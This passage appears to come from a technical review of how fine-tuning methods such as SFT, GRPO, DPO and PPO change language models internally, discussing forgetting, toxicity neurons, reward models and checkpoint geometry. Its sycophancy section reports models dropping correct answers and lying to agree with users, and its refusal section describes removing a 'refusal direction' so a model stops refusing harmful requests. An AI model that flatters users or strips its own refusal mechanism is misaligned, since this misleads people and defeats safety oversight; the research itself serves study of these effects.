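| Offline GRPO | All answers, weighted by advantage | about 0.74 | 18.5° |
| DPO | Pairs of one correct and one wrong answer | about 0.06 | 54.6° |
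| Online GRPO | Samples from the current model | 0.025 | Not reported |

Dropping the wrong answers or weighting them by reward hardly changed the direction of the update. This would be unsurprising if most of the teacher's answers were correct, because the model would then have trained on nearly the same text under each loss.

DFT uses no reward, yet it changes the direction more than offline GRPO does. When SFT is rewritten as a policy gradient, an inverse-probability reward appears. DFT's weight cancels that reward, so learning shifts towards examples to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, as it does in reward training.

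Nikolich and colleagues report that offline GRPO's update is 67% orthogonal to SFT's and online GRPO's 99.8%. These percentages are ratios of lengths. They come from removing the SFT direction from an update and dividing the length of what is left by the original length, so offline GRPO's figure follows from its cosine:

$$\sqrt{1-0.74^2}=0.67$$

The SFT direction still accounts for 55% of the squared length of offline GRPO's update, and offline GRPO stayed in the same basin as SFT.

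The researchers attribute online GRPO's near-complete orthogonality to on-policy sampling, because online and offline GRPO have the same kind of loss. But online GRPO's update was also nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.16) to that of online DAPO, a close variant that also samples from the current model. If on-policy training had a characteristic direction, these two updates should have shared it. A simpler possibility is that both updates were small and noisy, since online GRPO's was about a tenth as long as SFT's. The online run was also shorter, at 600 steps rather than 1,000, and the paper gives inconsistent learning rates for it.

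Other controls in the same paper show how much the cosine depends on the training set-up. Two SFT runs with different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. LoRA starts from a random matrix $A$, so runs with different seeds had updates that read from different input directions. Their main output directions agreed at 0.99, and mixing the two updates produced no barrier, so the runs had learned much the same solution in different weights. Cosines between losses are therefore meaningful only when the runs share a starting $A$, as those in the table do.

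Raising the learning rate tenfold with the same loss also gave a cosine of about 0.55, a bigger change of direction than offline GRPO produced. DPO used a learning rate ten times lower than the other offline losses and trained on about 1,800 pairs, compared with their 75,000 or so answers, so its near-zero cosine can't be attributed to its loss.

### Whether DPO moved or the others did

The hidden states showed a similar pattern. SFT and RIFT had a CKA above 0.99 in every layer. When Nikolich and colleagues compared DPO with offline GRPO and DFT, CKA started near 0.93 and fell to about 0.45 in the last third of the network. They describe this as DPO's late layers collapsing, but a low CKA between two models doesn't show which of them moved away from the starting model.

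Most of the other evidence suggests that DPO stayed near the base model while the others moved away from it. DPO's update was 13 times smaller than SFT's. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the starting model scored 94.0% and DPO 94.2%, while SFT fell to 87.6% and offline GRPO to 87.3%. Models that learned to imitate the same teacher would also resemble one another, whichever of these losses they used.

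Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found a larger change in representations after SFT than after DPO. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to increase or decrease two behaviours, repeating itself and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each behaviour, they selected a few dozen neurons whose activity predicted it and found the main directions of variation among those neurons before and after training. The mean principal angle from the base model's directions was 7.6 degrees after DPO and 25.1 degrees after SFT.

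However, DPO also changed these models' behaviour less. On the first of two behaviour measures, the model trained with SFT towards sycophancy scored 0.886 and the one trained away from it scored 0.442. The two DPO models scored 0.370 and 0.342. One would expect a method that barely changes the behaviour to preserve the geometry behind it.

The mode-connectivity result is weak evidence that DPO had moved far away. Nikolich and colleagues report a sharp barrier between RIFT and DPO, but the losses they quote (3.82, 7.06 and 8.64) keep rising up to the DPO end instead of peaking in between. They also measured the probability of the final answer alone, immediately after the question. DPO's model wrote long solutions first, so it gave an immediate answer little probability, however good it was at maths.

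A small weight update can still greatly change hidden states, and a single outlier column in one model can sharply lower CKA. The paper doesn't report CKA between each trained model and the starting model, which would be the direct test. That test would need many more prompts than the 100 used in the original comparison, which are too few for a reliable CKA.

### Why on-policy training stays close to the base model

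*RL's Razor* offers a general explanation for why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. When a new task has many good solutions, on-policy training tends to find one that keeps the model's output probabilities close to the base model's, which protects older skills. SFT moves the model toward the distribution its training answers come from, even if that distribution is far from the base model's.

In a toy version of the argument, the model labels a picture of an even digit, and any even label counts as correct. Suppose the base model gives probability to only four labels.

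| Label | Base model | Base model's correct samples | Annotator who always writes 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 8 (correct) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 (wrong) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Both new distributions give only correct answers. Keeping the model's own correct samples preserves the three-to-one ratio between "2" and "8", and *RL's Razor* proves that no other distribution that gives only correct answers has a lower KL divergence from the base model. The minimum is $-\ln(0.3+0.1)=0.92$, which depends only on how often the base model was right.

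A policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 repeatedly moves the model towards its own correct samples. The paper proves that this process ends at the perfect policy closest to the base model if each update fits the samples exactly or almost exactly and the set of possible models has a convenient mathematical shape. The set of models a neural network can represent generally doesn't have that shape, and ordinary gradient steps don't fit the samples that closely. In the example, a policy gradient raises the logit of "2" three times as fast as that of "8", so "2" ends up with more than 75% of the probability.

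To test the idea where training can run to convergence, the researchers used a small image network. They pretrained it on two tasks, labelling digits as odd or even in this way and recognising clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across hundreds of runs with different methods and learning rates, they compared forgetting with the KL divergence on the new task:

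$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. A quadratic curve through the points had an $R^2$ of 0.96, which means that KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. SFT and RL fell on the same curve. (The theorem concerns KL divergence in the other direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.)

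The researchers then calculated, for each image, the correct label distribution closest to the base model's and used it to generate SFT labels. This "oracle" SFT forgot even less than RL. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary SFT, so in this setting the gap comes from the choice of labels rather than the loss. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched that network on both tasks.

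In the language-model experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, without a KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, RL preserved scores on unrelated benchmarks much better than SFT. The $R^2$ for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71, but still substantial.

On the science questions they also separated two differences between SFT and GRPO, the source of the answers and the use of wrong ones:

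| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's samples | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Other models' answers | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a preference loss similar to DPO but without a reference model. Both methods in the top row caused little forgetting, while both in the bottom row caused a lot. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 amounts to SFT on the current model's correct answers, so it differs from ordinary SFT in the source of the answers but not in the form of the loss. This comparison separates loss from data more cleanly than any other in this group of experiments.

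### What happened to the hidden states

*RL's Razor* contains two results about hidden states that seem to conflict. In the small image network, the size of the activation change predicted forgetting poorly, with an $R^2$ between 0.52 and 0.55. Networks trained with different objectives forgot different amounts even when their activations changed by the same amount. Measures of weight change were also poor predictors, with $R^2$ values from 0.34 to 0.58.

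In the language models, though, the two methods produced clearly different hidden states. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the RL model had a CKNNA (a measure of whether texts keep the same neighbours) of 0.94 with the base model, and the SFT model had 0.56, although both had similar accuracy on the new task.

The two results are compatible because the image experiment measured how far activations moved, and activations can all move uniformly while every text keeps the same neighbours. The language-model result compares two kinds of model and doesn't fit a relationship across many runs, so it can't show that CKNNA would predict forgetting any better.

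The paper doesn't report CKNNA for REINFORCE or SimPO, so the hidden-state gap could come from on-policy sampling or from some other difference between GRPO and SFT. Measuring CKNNA for REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 would distinguish these explanations. A score near 0.94 would mean that the usual SFT loss preserves the hidden-state geometry when the current model generates the answers.

*PRISM* (2026) also found that RL changed representations little. Linear CKA between models before and after RL stayed above 0.998 at every layer in three model families. Mid-training, a stage of further training on selected data before RL, lowered CKA noticeably in some layers, so the measure could detect change. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders and found that most features remained shared with the base model after either SFT or RL.

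The claim that RL changes only a small fraction of the weights needs more caution. *RL's Razor* found that most of this sparsity in its experiments came from the number format. Bfloat16 stores few digits, so very small weight updates are lost to rounding. The same training in 32-bit precision gave identical performance but changed weights throughout the network.

### Own answers and current answers

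*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that on-policy data protects old skills, in experiments with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. After training on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.1 points with SFT but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost none.

Their explanation starts from the puzzle that RL should, given its objective, make a model forget more than SFT does. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the model, which penalises the model for missing anything the ideal policy does. RL with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which lets a model settle on one good kind of answer and neglect others.

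In a simulation with bell curves, the RL-like objective caused more forgetting than the SFT-like one, as long as the model was a single curve that had to stretch or move from the old skill to the new one. By the time the model had learned the new skill, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.70 under the RL-like objective and 0.64 under the SFT-like one.

The result reversed when the model had two curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The RL-like objective moved the second curve to the new target and left the first almost unchanged. The SFT-like objective took probability from the first curve to cover the target, and the overlap with the old skill fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the two-curve case. But their SFT-like runs needed a higher learning rate to reach the target, and the RL-like objective also caused forgetting when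 the target was far away.

The language-model experiments ruled out two other explanations for the low forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, without GRPO's group-based advantage, also forgot little, although they often learned much less, which makes low forgetting easier to achieve.

Their most informative comparison concerns SFT on a model's own answers. They sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. The argument in *RL's Razor* implies that these answers come from the correct distribution closest to the base model, so forgetting should be slight. Yet the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks after this training on MMLU, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. When they generated new answers at the start of every epoch instead, other models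 reached accuracy similar to SFT's with little or no forgetting.

A property of the policy gradient may explain why fresh samples help. If every sample is correct and has a weight of 1, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

Once the model answers a prompt correctly every time, the average update from its fresh samples in reinforcement training is zero, because the probabilities of all its possible answers always sum to 1 and a constant has no gradient. Supervised training on five stored answers continues to change the model until it gives all its probability to those five wordings. The small image network had only ten labels, so its sampled labels could represent the oracle distribution well, but a handful of answers can't represent all the ways to write out a solution.

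The measured KL divergences, 39.3 for the Llama model trained on its stored answers and 4.1 for GRPO, fit this account. But Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence predicts forgetting only imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.52. SFT on another model's answers often had a higher KL divergence than SFT on the model's own answers but caused less forgetting. They pooled tasks whose KL divergences ranged from below 1 to over 1,000, which would weaken any relationship that holds within each task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a clearer exception, in which the RL model had a larger KL divergence than the SFT model but kept more of the old skill and of the attention heads that supported it.

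The learning rate remains a serious confound. Chen and colleagues tried a tenfold lower rate for SFT, which reduced forgetting but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task. *RL's Razor* swept overlapping ranges of learning rates for SFT and RL, so the difference in forgetting doesn't depend on a gap as large as the fifty-fold one in Huan and colleagues' settings. For language models, though, its SFT sweep went no lower than $10^{-5}$. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) claims in its subtitle that SFT forgets far less than people think, and objects that many studies fix one recipe or choose the learning rate by performance on the new task. It cites earlier work in which smaller rates reduced the damage while keeping comparable gains.

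### How much of GRPO's advantage comes from fresh samples

On-policy sampling may explain why RL forgets less, but not what it learns. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on counting problems, such as filtering a range of integers and finding the median. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same 73 prompts and automatic checker. The fine-tuning runs used correct answers that the base model generated once, before training.

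| Method | Rounds of new samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 67.3% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 1 | 66.9% |
| Iterated version | 3 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 300 | 77.8% |

Three rounds of sampling closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between the single-round version and GRPO, or about 30%. This estimate is rough because the iterated version also took more optimiser steps, and running the same model on a different machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

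The other 70% can't be attributed to GRPO's loss alone, because GRPO also refreshed its samples a hundred times as often, generated more of them, used a higher learning rate and learned from wrong answers. Chaudhry notes that other studies found little gap when the fine-tuning method resampled at every iteration. The experiment measured accuracy on the new task, so it doesn't contradict the finding that on-policy data reduces forgetting.

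Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that learning from wrong answers matters even when rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO both use on-policy samples. They trained small transformers to shorten strings of symbols by fixed rules, so a program could check every step, but both methods learned only from the final result. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which discards wrong answers, improved faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers, kept improving and solved many more of the hard problems.

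The fine-tuned model had picked up many invalid steps. A solution can contain an invalid step and still end with the right symbol, and fine-tuning then copies the whole solution. GRPO compares it with failed attempts at the same prompt. If $k^+$ of the $n$ correct attempts and $k^-$ of the $G-n$ failed ones contain a given step, GRPO's push on that step is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

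Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, and an invalid step appears in one of the correct attempts and three of the failed ones. The step's frequency in correct attempts minus its frequency in failed ones is $0.25-0.75=-0.5$, so GRPO makes the step less likely, while fine-tuning on the correct attempts makes it more likely.

The two experiments also suggest different kinds of internal change. Chaudhry's base model could already solve 98% of the sampled test problems when given 64 attempts at each. GRPO didn't raise that figure but made the existing solutions more reliable, which might need only small changes to existing features. On Abdulsalam and colleagues' hardest problems, the base model found no solution in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved many of them by merging several steps into a single valid step that had never appeared in pretraining. If reward training builds new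 internal features, problems like these are the best place to look for them.

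## What training on human preferences changes inside a model

A base model can often already write the preferred response, even if its usual answer is less polite or less safe. Preference training could therefore work mainly by changing how a model uses representations it already has. The evidence supports this for toxicity and for agreeing with users. The evidence is more mixed for refusal, where SFT seems to produce much of the behavior before preference training starts.

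### Reading the feedback from a model's activations

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of the feedback in tuned models. They trained three models of 70 to 160 million parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that clips its updates as GRPO does. The reward was the sum of word scores from VADER, a lexicon of words that people rated from −4 to +4. In separate runs, they used DPO to train these models and the larger Gemma-2b-it to be either more helpful and harmless or more toxic.

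They then took the five MLP blocks whose weights had moved furthest. (An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) A sparse autoencoder rewrote each block's activations as a combination of features, few of them active at once. The inputs came in threes, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful". If $a(x)$ is the autoencoder's output, the labels for the positive and negative texts were

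$$\Delta^+=\|a(x^+)-a(x^0)\|,\qquad \Delta^-=-\|a(x^-)-a(x^0)\|$$

The researchers took the size of each label from the model and set its sign by whether the text was positive, which they already knew. They then trained a linear probe to predict the labels from the activations.

For the DPO models, the probe only had to classify texts as positive or negative, and it was at least 99.8% accurate in all eight cases. Recovering the graded VADER scores worked much less well:

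| Model | Kendall's tau with VADER | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76% | 84% |

Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.093 means the probe ordered about 55% of pairs correctly. This is hard to reconcile with Pythia-160m's sign accuracy. On a list with equal numbers of positive and negative words, that accuracy alone would give a tau of about 0.25 or more, unless the probe ordered words within each group worse than chance. The two tests may have used different or very unbalanced sets of words.

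As a check, GPT-4 described the autoencoder features and picked out those related to sentiment. These features were two to five times as active as the average feature on words for which the probe predicted strong positive feedback. Deleting them lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m but did not change the average of 1.43 in GPT-Neo.

The near-perfect classification shows that the activations separate good texts from bad ones, but a model could have learned that distinction before it received any feedback. The baseline was a regression with random weights. The same probe on the untuned model would be a better baseline, because only the improvement over it could come from preference training. That baseline might be high. In Lee, Bai and colleagues' *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a linear probe identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy from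 the hidden states of GPT-2-medium before any preference training.

### Toxicity after DPO

Lee and colleagues went on to ask what DPO does with such a representation. An MLP block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=g(k_i\cdot x)$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The key vector and the activation function $g$ determine how strongly a hidden state $x$ activates the neuron, which then adds its value vector to the hidden state. The researchers selected the 128 value vectors closest to their toxicity probe. Many of these vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults, and subtracting just one of them from the last layer made the output less toxic.

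"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" examines a language model trained with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every group of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values. The value vectors that promote toxic text remained. Small changes spread over many earlier neurons had shifted the hidden states, so that they activated the toxic neurons less strongly. Multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten brought the score back to 0.458.

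That reversal proves that the model could still produce toxic text, but not that DPO had worked by reducing those neurons' activations, because increasing a toxic neuron's activation would make almost any model more toxic. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation directly. They ran the original model with chosen neurons set to their average activations in the DPO-trained model, a form of activation patching. If DPO worked through those neurons, the patch should reproduce most of DPO's effect.

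| Toxicity score | GPT-2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four large groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO model | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons explained 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and about 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from tiny shifts across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons wrote less in the toxic direction than before, and the others wrote more.

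The four groups contain all the neurons in the first half, sorted by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative. Patching them leaves out every neuron that had the opposite effect, so it's unsurprising that the patch sometimes beat DPO. The result confirms that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it doesn't show that the four groups are separate mechanisms.

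This revision doesn't change Lee and colleagues' main finding that DPO left the components for producing toxic text in place and changed how strongly the model used them. Both teams suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the weight changes small, but neither tested DPO without the penalty. DPO's updates were also small in Nikolich and colleagues' comparison of losses, possibly because of the training settings.

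### Is preference training a constant push?

If DPO mostly shifts hidden states, perhaps adding one fixed vector could replace it. For a single next token there is a simple argument for this, which *MetaSteer* (2026) sets out. The normalising term cancels when we compare two tokens after the same prompt, so

$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)=h(x)\cdot(u_{y^+}-u_{y^-})$$

Moving the hidden state along the difference between the two readout vectors always favours the preferred token. The paper therefore approximates DPO as adding a roughly constant vector to the last hidden state. For longer responses, the identity is exact only at the first token where the two responses differ. A varied dataset contains thousands of such token pairs, each with its own direction.

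*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) tested how much adding a single vector to a model's activations reduces the preference loss on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs. The vector was the average difference between the activations for preferred and rejected responses, computed from 1,000 samples. Adding it everywhere cut the loss from 6.99 to 5.39, but a method that chose its adjustments separately for each context did better. General helpfulness needs different changes in different contexts, while a narrow aim such as avoiding insults may need little more than a shift in one direction.

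*The Value Axis* (2026) studied an even narrower preference by training 50 models with DPO, each to prefer one word. It had already found a direction in the hidden states that it interprets as encoding whether the model is on the right track. After training, 44 of the 50 models were more likely to place the preferred word highest along this direction, with an average rise of 15.2 percentage points. DPO had therefore changed the word's position along an existing direction. But shifting the hidden states of an option in the prompt along this direction didn't make the models choose that option more often, while shifting them along a different direction did. The first direction may therefore reflect the new preference without causing the choice.

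### What carries over from base to chat models

Most comparisons of base and chat models cover all of post-training, including SFT, so they can't isolate the effects of preference training. They do show which representations the base model already had. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's Instruct version and with the SFT stage of Tülu 3, which starts from the same base model. It also reports similar tests on Mistral.

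To locate knowledge, the researchers gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from a true statement about Paris. If the replacement moved the model's output towards "true", that hidden state carried the knowledge. The maps of these locations correlated at 0.98 or more between the base and tuned Llama models. Hidden states from the base model also worked when inserted into the tuned models, but those from the tuned models often failed in the base model. Post-training apparently kept the old encodings readable and added some that the base model couldn't use.

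The truth direction is the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. It carried over almost completely from the base model to the tuned models. A probe built from the base model's direction was within four percentage points of the Instruct model's own probe on all six test sets, and often slightly better. Adding the base model's direction also changed the tuned models' true-or-false answers about as well as adding their own.

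Refusal was different. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then removed this direction from the Instruct model to suppress refusals, or added it to cause them:

| Source of the direction | Refusals of harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
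| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Tülu SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

A crude refusal direction exists before post-training. The base model's direction raised that model's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the direction and that the base model's version has limited use afterwards, although it made the Tülu SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Preference training isn't needed to develop the crude direction. The Tülu model had only gone through SFT, but it refused 99% of harmful requests, and its direction worked well in a model that another company had tuned on different data.

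To study confidence, Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, which make the whole output distribution sharper or flatter with little effect on the ranking of tokens. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons can't explain why the models differ in confidence. The toxicity results are a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, since DPO changed behaviour through neurons whose weights hardly moved. Entropy neurons with the same weights could still fire more strongly after post-training. Measuring their activations on the same texts and then patching them would detect this change, which a comparison of weights would miss.

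### Truth, lies and agreeing with the user

The transfer of the truth direction has a limit. Du and colleagues used short factual statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) also tested sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its original answer to match the belief of a user who claims expertise. The researchers trained probes on ordinary truths, such as facts and definitions, and measured how well the probes detected these lies. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random honest answer as more truthful than a random lie, so guessing gives 0.5.

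For Llama's 70-billion-parameter models, the score was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. The 8-billion-parameter chat model scored 0.59. Post-training had made the direction for sycophantic lies less aligned with the direction for ordinary falsehoods. A lie detector trained on plain factual statements could therefore detect ordinary falsehoods in a chat model but miss lies told to please a user. The different kinds of truth and lie still shared a direction, since a probe trained on all of them together did well on each. But steering along this shared direction slightly worsened the models' answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

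Ying and colleagues suggest that this rearrangement may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, give a reason to doubt that base models are less sycophantic. They measured how often models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". Base models seem resistant in chat format mostly because they rarely answer correctly in that format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. When base and chat models were both given plain text, post-training significantly reduced how often correct answers were abandoned in four of six models.

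The mechanism also exists before post-training. In three of five models, eight attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) accounted for 69–92% of the changed answers across four kinds of hint. Replacing a tuned model's query and output weights for such heads with the base model's barely changed how often it caved. Fine-tuning the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints was enough to make it cave in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Here SFT activated existing heads in chat format, before any preference training.

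Later training can still change how strongly the hints work. Their effect was larger in the final checkpoint, which adds RLVR, than in the DPO checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests. Swapping the two checkpoints' attention patterns in six middle layers transferred 61–73% of the difference in the effect of suggested answers.

Training against sycophancy appears to leave the underlying circuit in place too. According to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B agreed with users' errors about a tenth as often as Llama-3.1-70B, but the attention heads behind the behaviour still had a causal effect. The paper's probes also still worked after DPO aimed at reducing sycophancy. Those probes transferred from sycophancy to lying, which seems to contradict Ying and colleagues. Both results could be true, because the two studies used different kinds of lie and Ying and colleagues found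 a direction common to all their datasets.

### What a reward model inherits

A reward model's hidden states start out as those of a language model, but the vector that turns them into a score usually starts out random, so the first updates push them in an arbitrary direction. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) warns that this can distort pretrained features and make the scores less reliable on unfamiliar text. Its remedy keeps the original language head and trains both heads on the same hidden states:

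$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

The second term preserves the hidden states' ability to generate text, and may also preserve value biases from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about love and friendship. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same contrast in their token probabilities.

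To rule out differences in preference data, the researchers trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical pairs with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed there. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more were needed to largely remove the gap, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much data. Reward models with the text-preserving term had a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training data also differed, so the term is only a possible cause.

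This is good evidence that a reward model inherits preferences, but it comes from scores, and Christian and colleagues leave open how the hidden states represent those preferences. The loss depends only on the comparisons in the data, and few of those are between "love" and "freedom". After training, the difference between the two words' scores may therefore depend mostly on the base model's existing geometry. Adding a few hundred such comparisons and tracking both words' hidden states would test this.

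Ordinary language models also contain much of the information a reward model needs. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), a linear classifier used the average hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a worked solution was correct, with about 80% accuracy. Accuracy was similar at every layer, including early ones that have done little computation, so part of the signal may be something simple, such as the solution's length or the type of problem.

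*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that, in the policy's deep layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels. Pairs with more similar states also received closer scores from a reward model. Neither result proves that preference training created the pattern, since a model might already separate good responses from bad ones in much the same way before RLHF.

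### DPO and PPO on the same preferences

In theory, the choice between DPO and RLHF with PPO need not matter. As *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows, both have the same optimal policy when they use the same preferences, reference model and penalty strength:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r^\star(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $r^\star$ is the reward that best fits the preference data. Even at this optimum, the two models could have different hidden states, and real training runs fall short of it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that both methods reach the best policy if the policy and the reward model are expressive enough, and that their results can differ otherwise. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that carefully tuned PPO can beat DPO in behavioural tests.

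Controlled comparisons of what the two methods do inside a model are few. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) comes close, though it compares weights rather than hidden states. It trained Llama-3.1-8B towards helpfulness and, separately, away from it, using DPO in one set of runs and PPO in another. It then compared the weight changes across three seeds:

| Average cosine between seeds | DPO | PPO |
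|---|---|---|
| Towards helpfulness | 0.998 | 0.925 |
| Away from helpfulness | 0.999 | 0.874 |
| Combined helpfulness vector | 0.999 | 0.257 |

The combined vector contrasts the two weight changes, so anything they share cancels out. The low value for PPO suggests that it moved the weights in much the same direction whichever behavior was rewarded, and that the part specific to helpfulness varied between seeds. The paper suggests noise in the reward as a possible cause. DPO trains on the same responses regardless of seed, whereas each PPO run generates its own, which would also make PPO less repeatable.

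*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) also proposes sampling as the explanation for a difference in activity between models trained with PPO or GRPO and models trained with DPO. With PPO or GRPO, the average strength of the internal connections rose, their activity became more varied, and a few very strong connections dominated less. DPO consistently produced only the last of these changes. In a replication with GRPO-type training, *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the rise in strength and the reduced dominance in every model and domain it tested, but not the rise in variety. On coding problems, the measure of variety fell from 0.255 to 0.020 in a model that had become better at them, so it is a poor guide to ability.

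The sampling explanation remains untested, but DPO could be used to test it. Researchers could fit a reward model to a set of preference pairs, then train the same SFT model in three ways: with ordinary DPO on the stored pairs, with DPO on fresh responses from the current model ranked by the reward model, and with PPO using the same reward model. If the hidden states from the second run resembled those from PPO more than those from ordinary DPO, by more than the variation between seeds, the source of the responses would matter more than the loss. The runs would have to end at a similar KL divergence from the starting model, because otherwise the comparison would mostly measure how far each had trained.

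## Released models measured through successive training stages

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during training. Researchers can run the same texts through each checkpoint and track how the hidden states change from one training stage to the next. These measurements cover full-scale models, which few developers train under several losses just to compare them, but they have far fewer controls than the matched experiments.

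### Effective rank during pretraining

Li and colleagues measured OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Ai2 trained the OLMo 2 models on about 4 trillion tokens, and EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on one dataset in a fixed order. At each checkpoint, Li's team ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and computed RankMe from the last layer's hidden state at each text's last token.

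The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went through three phases:

| Phase | Effective rank | The model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, while the learning rate is rising | Falls quickly | Writes repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Learns which short phrases are common |
| Contraction | Falls | Gets much better at factual questions |

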